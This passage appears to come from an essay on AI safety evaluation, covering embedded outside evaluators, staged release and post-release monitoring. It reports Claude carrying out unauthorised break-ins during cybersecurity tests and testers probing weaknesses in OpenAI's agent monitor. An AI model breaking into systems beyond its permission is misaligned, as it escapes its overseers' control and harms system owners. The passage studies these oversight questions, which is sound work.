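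Reporting results by group addresses benchmarks' omission of some speakers. It is expensive, because the rule of three applies to each group separately and each language needs people who can judge the answers. Safety work also carries a risk that speech research doesn't: a company that publishes its weakest language or topic shows attackers which weakness to exploit. The company could publish only the worst rate and give the details to regulators and outside evaluators, or delay publishing the details until it has fixed the weakness. Results by group also can't reveal failures in groups that nobody thought to define.

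### Independent testers inside companies

Outside testers can widen a narrow sample by trying things that the company didn't, and they have less reason to stop early. But limited access or time can restrict what they find. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only send a model requests and read its answers. The middle level adds some information about the model's internal workings, and the highest gives them full access to those workings and lets them train the model further. Apollo Research and the UK institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release.

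Anthropic and OpenAI both went further in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. The assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

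Evaluators with more access have already found problems. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. According to METR, they found several new weaknesses. Their work does not show how many remain.

The drawbacks fall mostly on the companies. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, that staff would need to spend time supervising them, and that releases could be delayed. They think companies can manage these risks with methods common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and records of which files each evaluator opened.

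It is harder to tell whether the testers are independent enough. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff, close social ties to Anthropic, and no authority that the company can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

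Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, offers a partial answer. If evaluators publish the evidence behind their conclusions, other scientists can form their own view and see which evaluators are too friendly. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing, but readers have to trust its judgement about the redacted evidence.

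METR's published criticisms of Anthropic count against the suspicion that METR is too friendly with the company to be candid. They don't resolve Gyges's point about authority, since an evaluator who finds a serious problem can report it but can't make the company stop.

Outside assessments also go out of date. METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risks from agents the companies use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a single month, and all four companies had newer models by the end of the year.

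### Staged release and monitoring

A test score alone can't show that a model is safe in use, but a developer can release the model gradually and collect evidence as people use it. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, gives the example of Waymo's driverless taxis. Waymo began with safety drivers in a few suburbs of Phoenix, where the roads form a grid and the weather is sunny, and expanded later. By June 2026, its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver and had 82% fewer injury crashes than people driving on the same roads.

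Waymo had several advantages that AI developers lack. A car stays inside its permitted area, crashes are easy to count, and human drivers provide a baseline. Most importantly, the company can learn from a crash and try again. An AI developer can restrict a model to a few trusted customers, but those customers may use it very differently from the public and are unlikely to include the people who would attack it. Staged release also costs the developer revenue while competitors sell their models to everyone.

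Monitoring after release continues the testing, and it has sampling problems too. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three unauthorised break-ins. It later found a fourth in transcripts of runs with internet access that it had left out of the search, an omission it noticed only while gathering material to share with METR.

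The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. This result is much stronger than the first one, but it covers only one kind of misbehaviour. Claude would not have reviewed an incident that left no sign of internet access. The judgement of what counted as serious was also made by Claude, which is one of the company's own models.

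Even perfect records would reveal an incident only after it had begun. Uuk and colleagues recommend monitoring after release but consider it insufficient for the worst cases, because people might fail to detect a severe loss of control, trace its cause, or reverse it.
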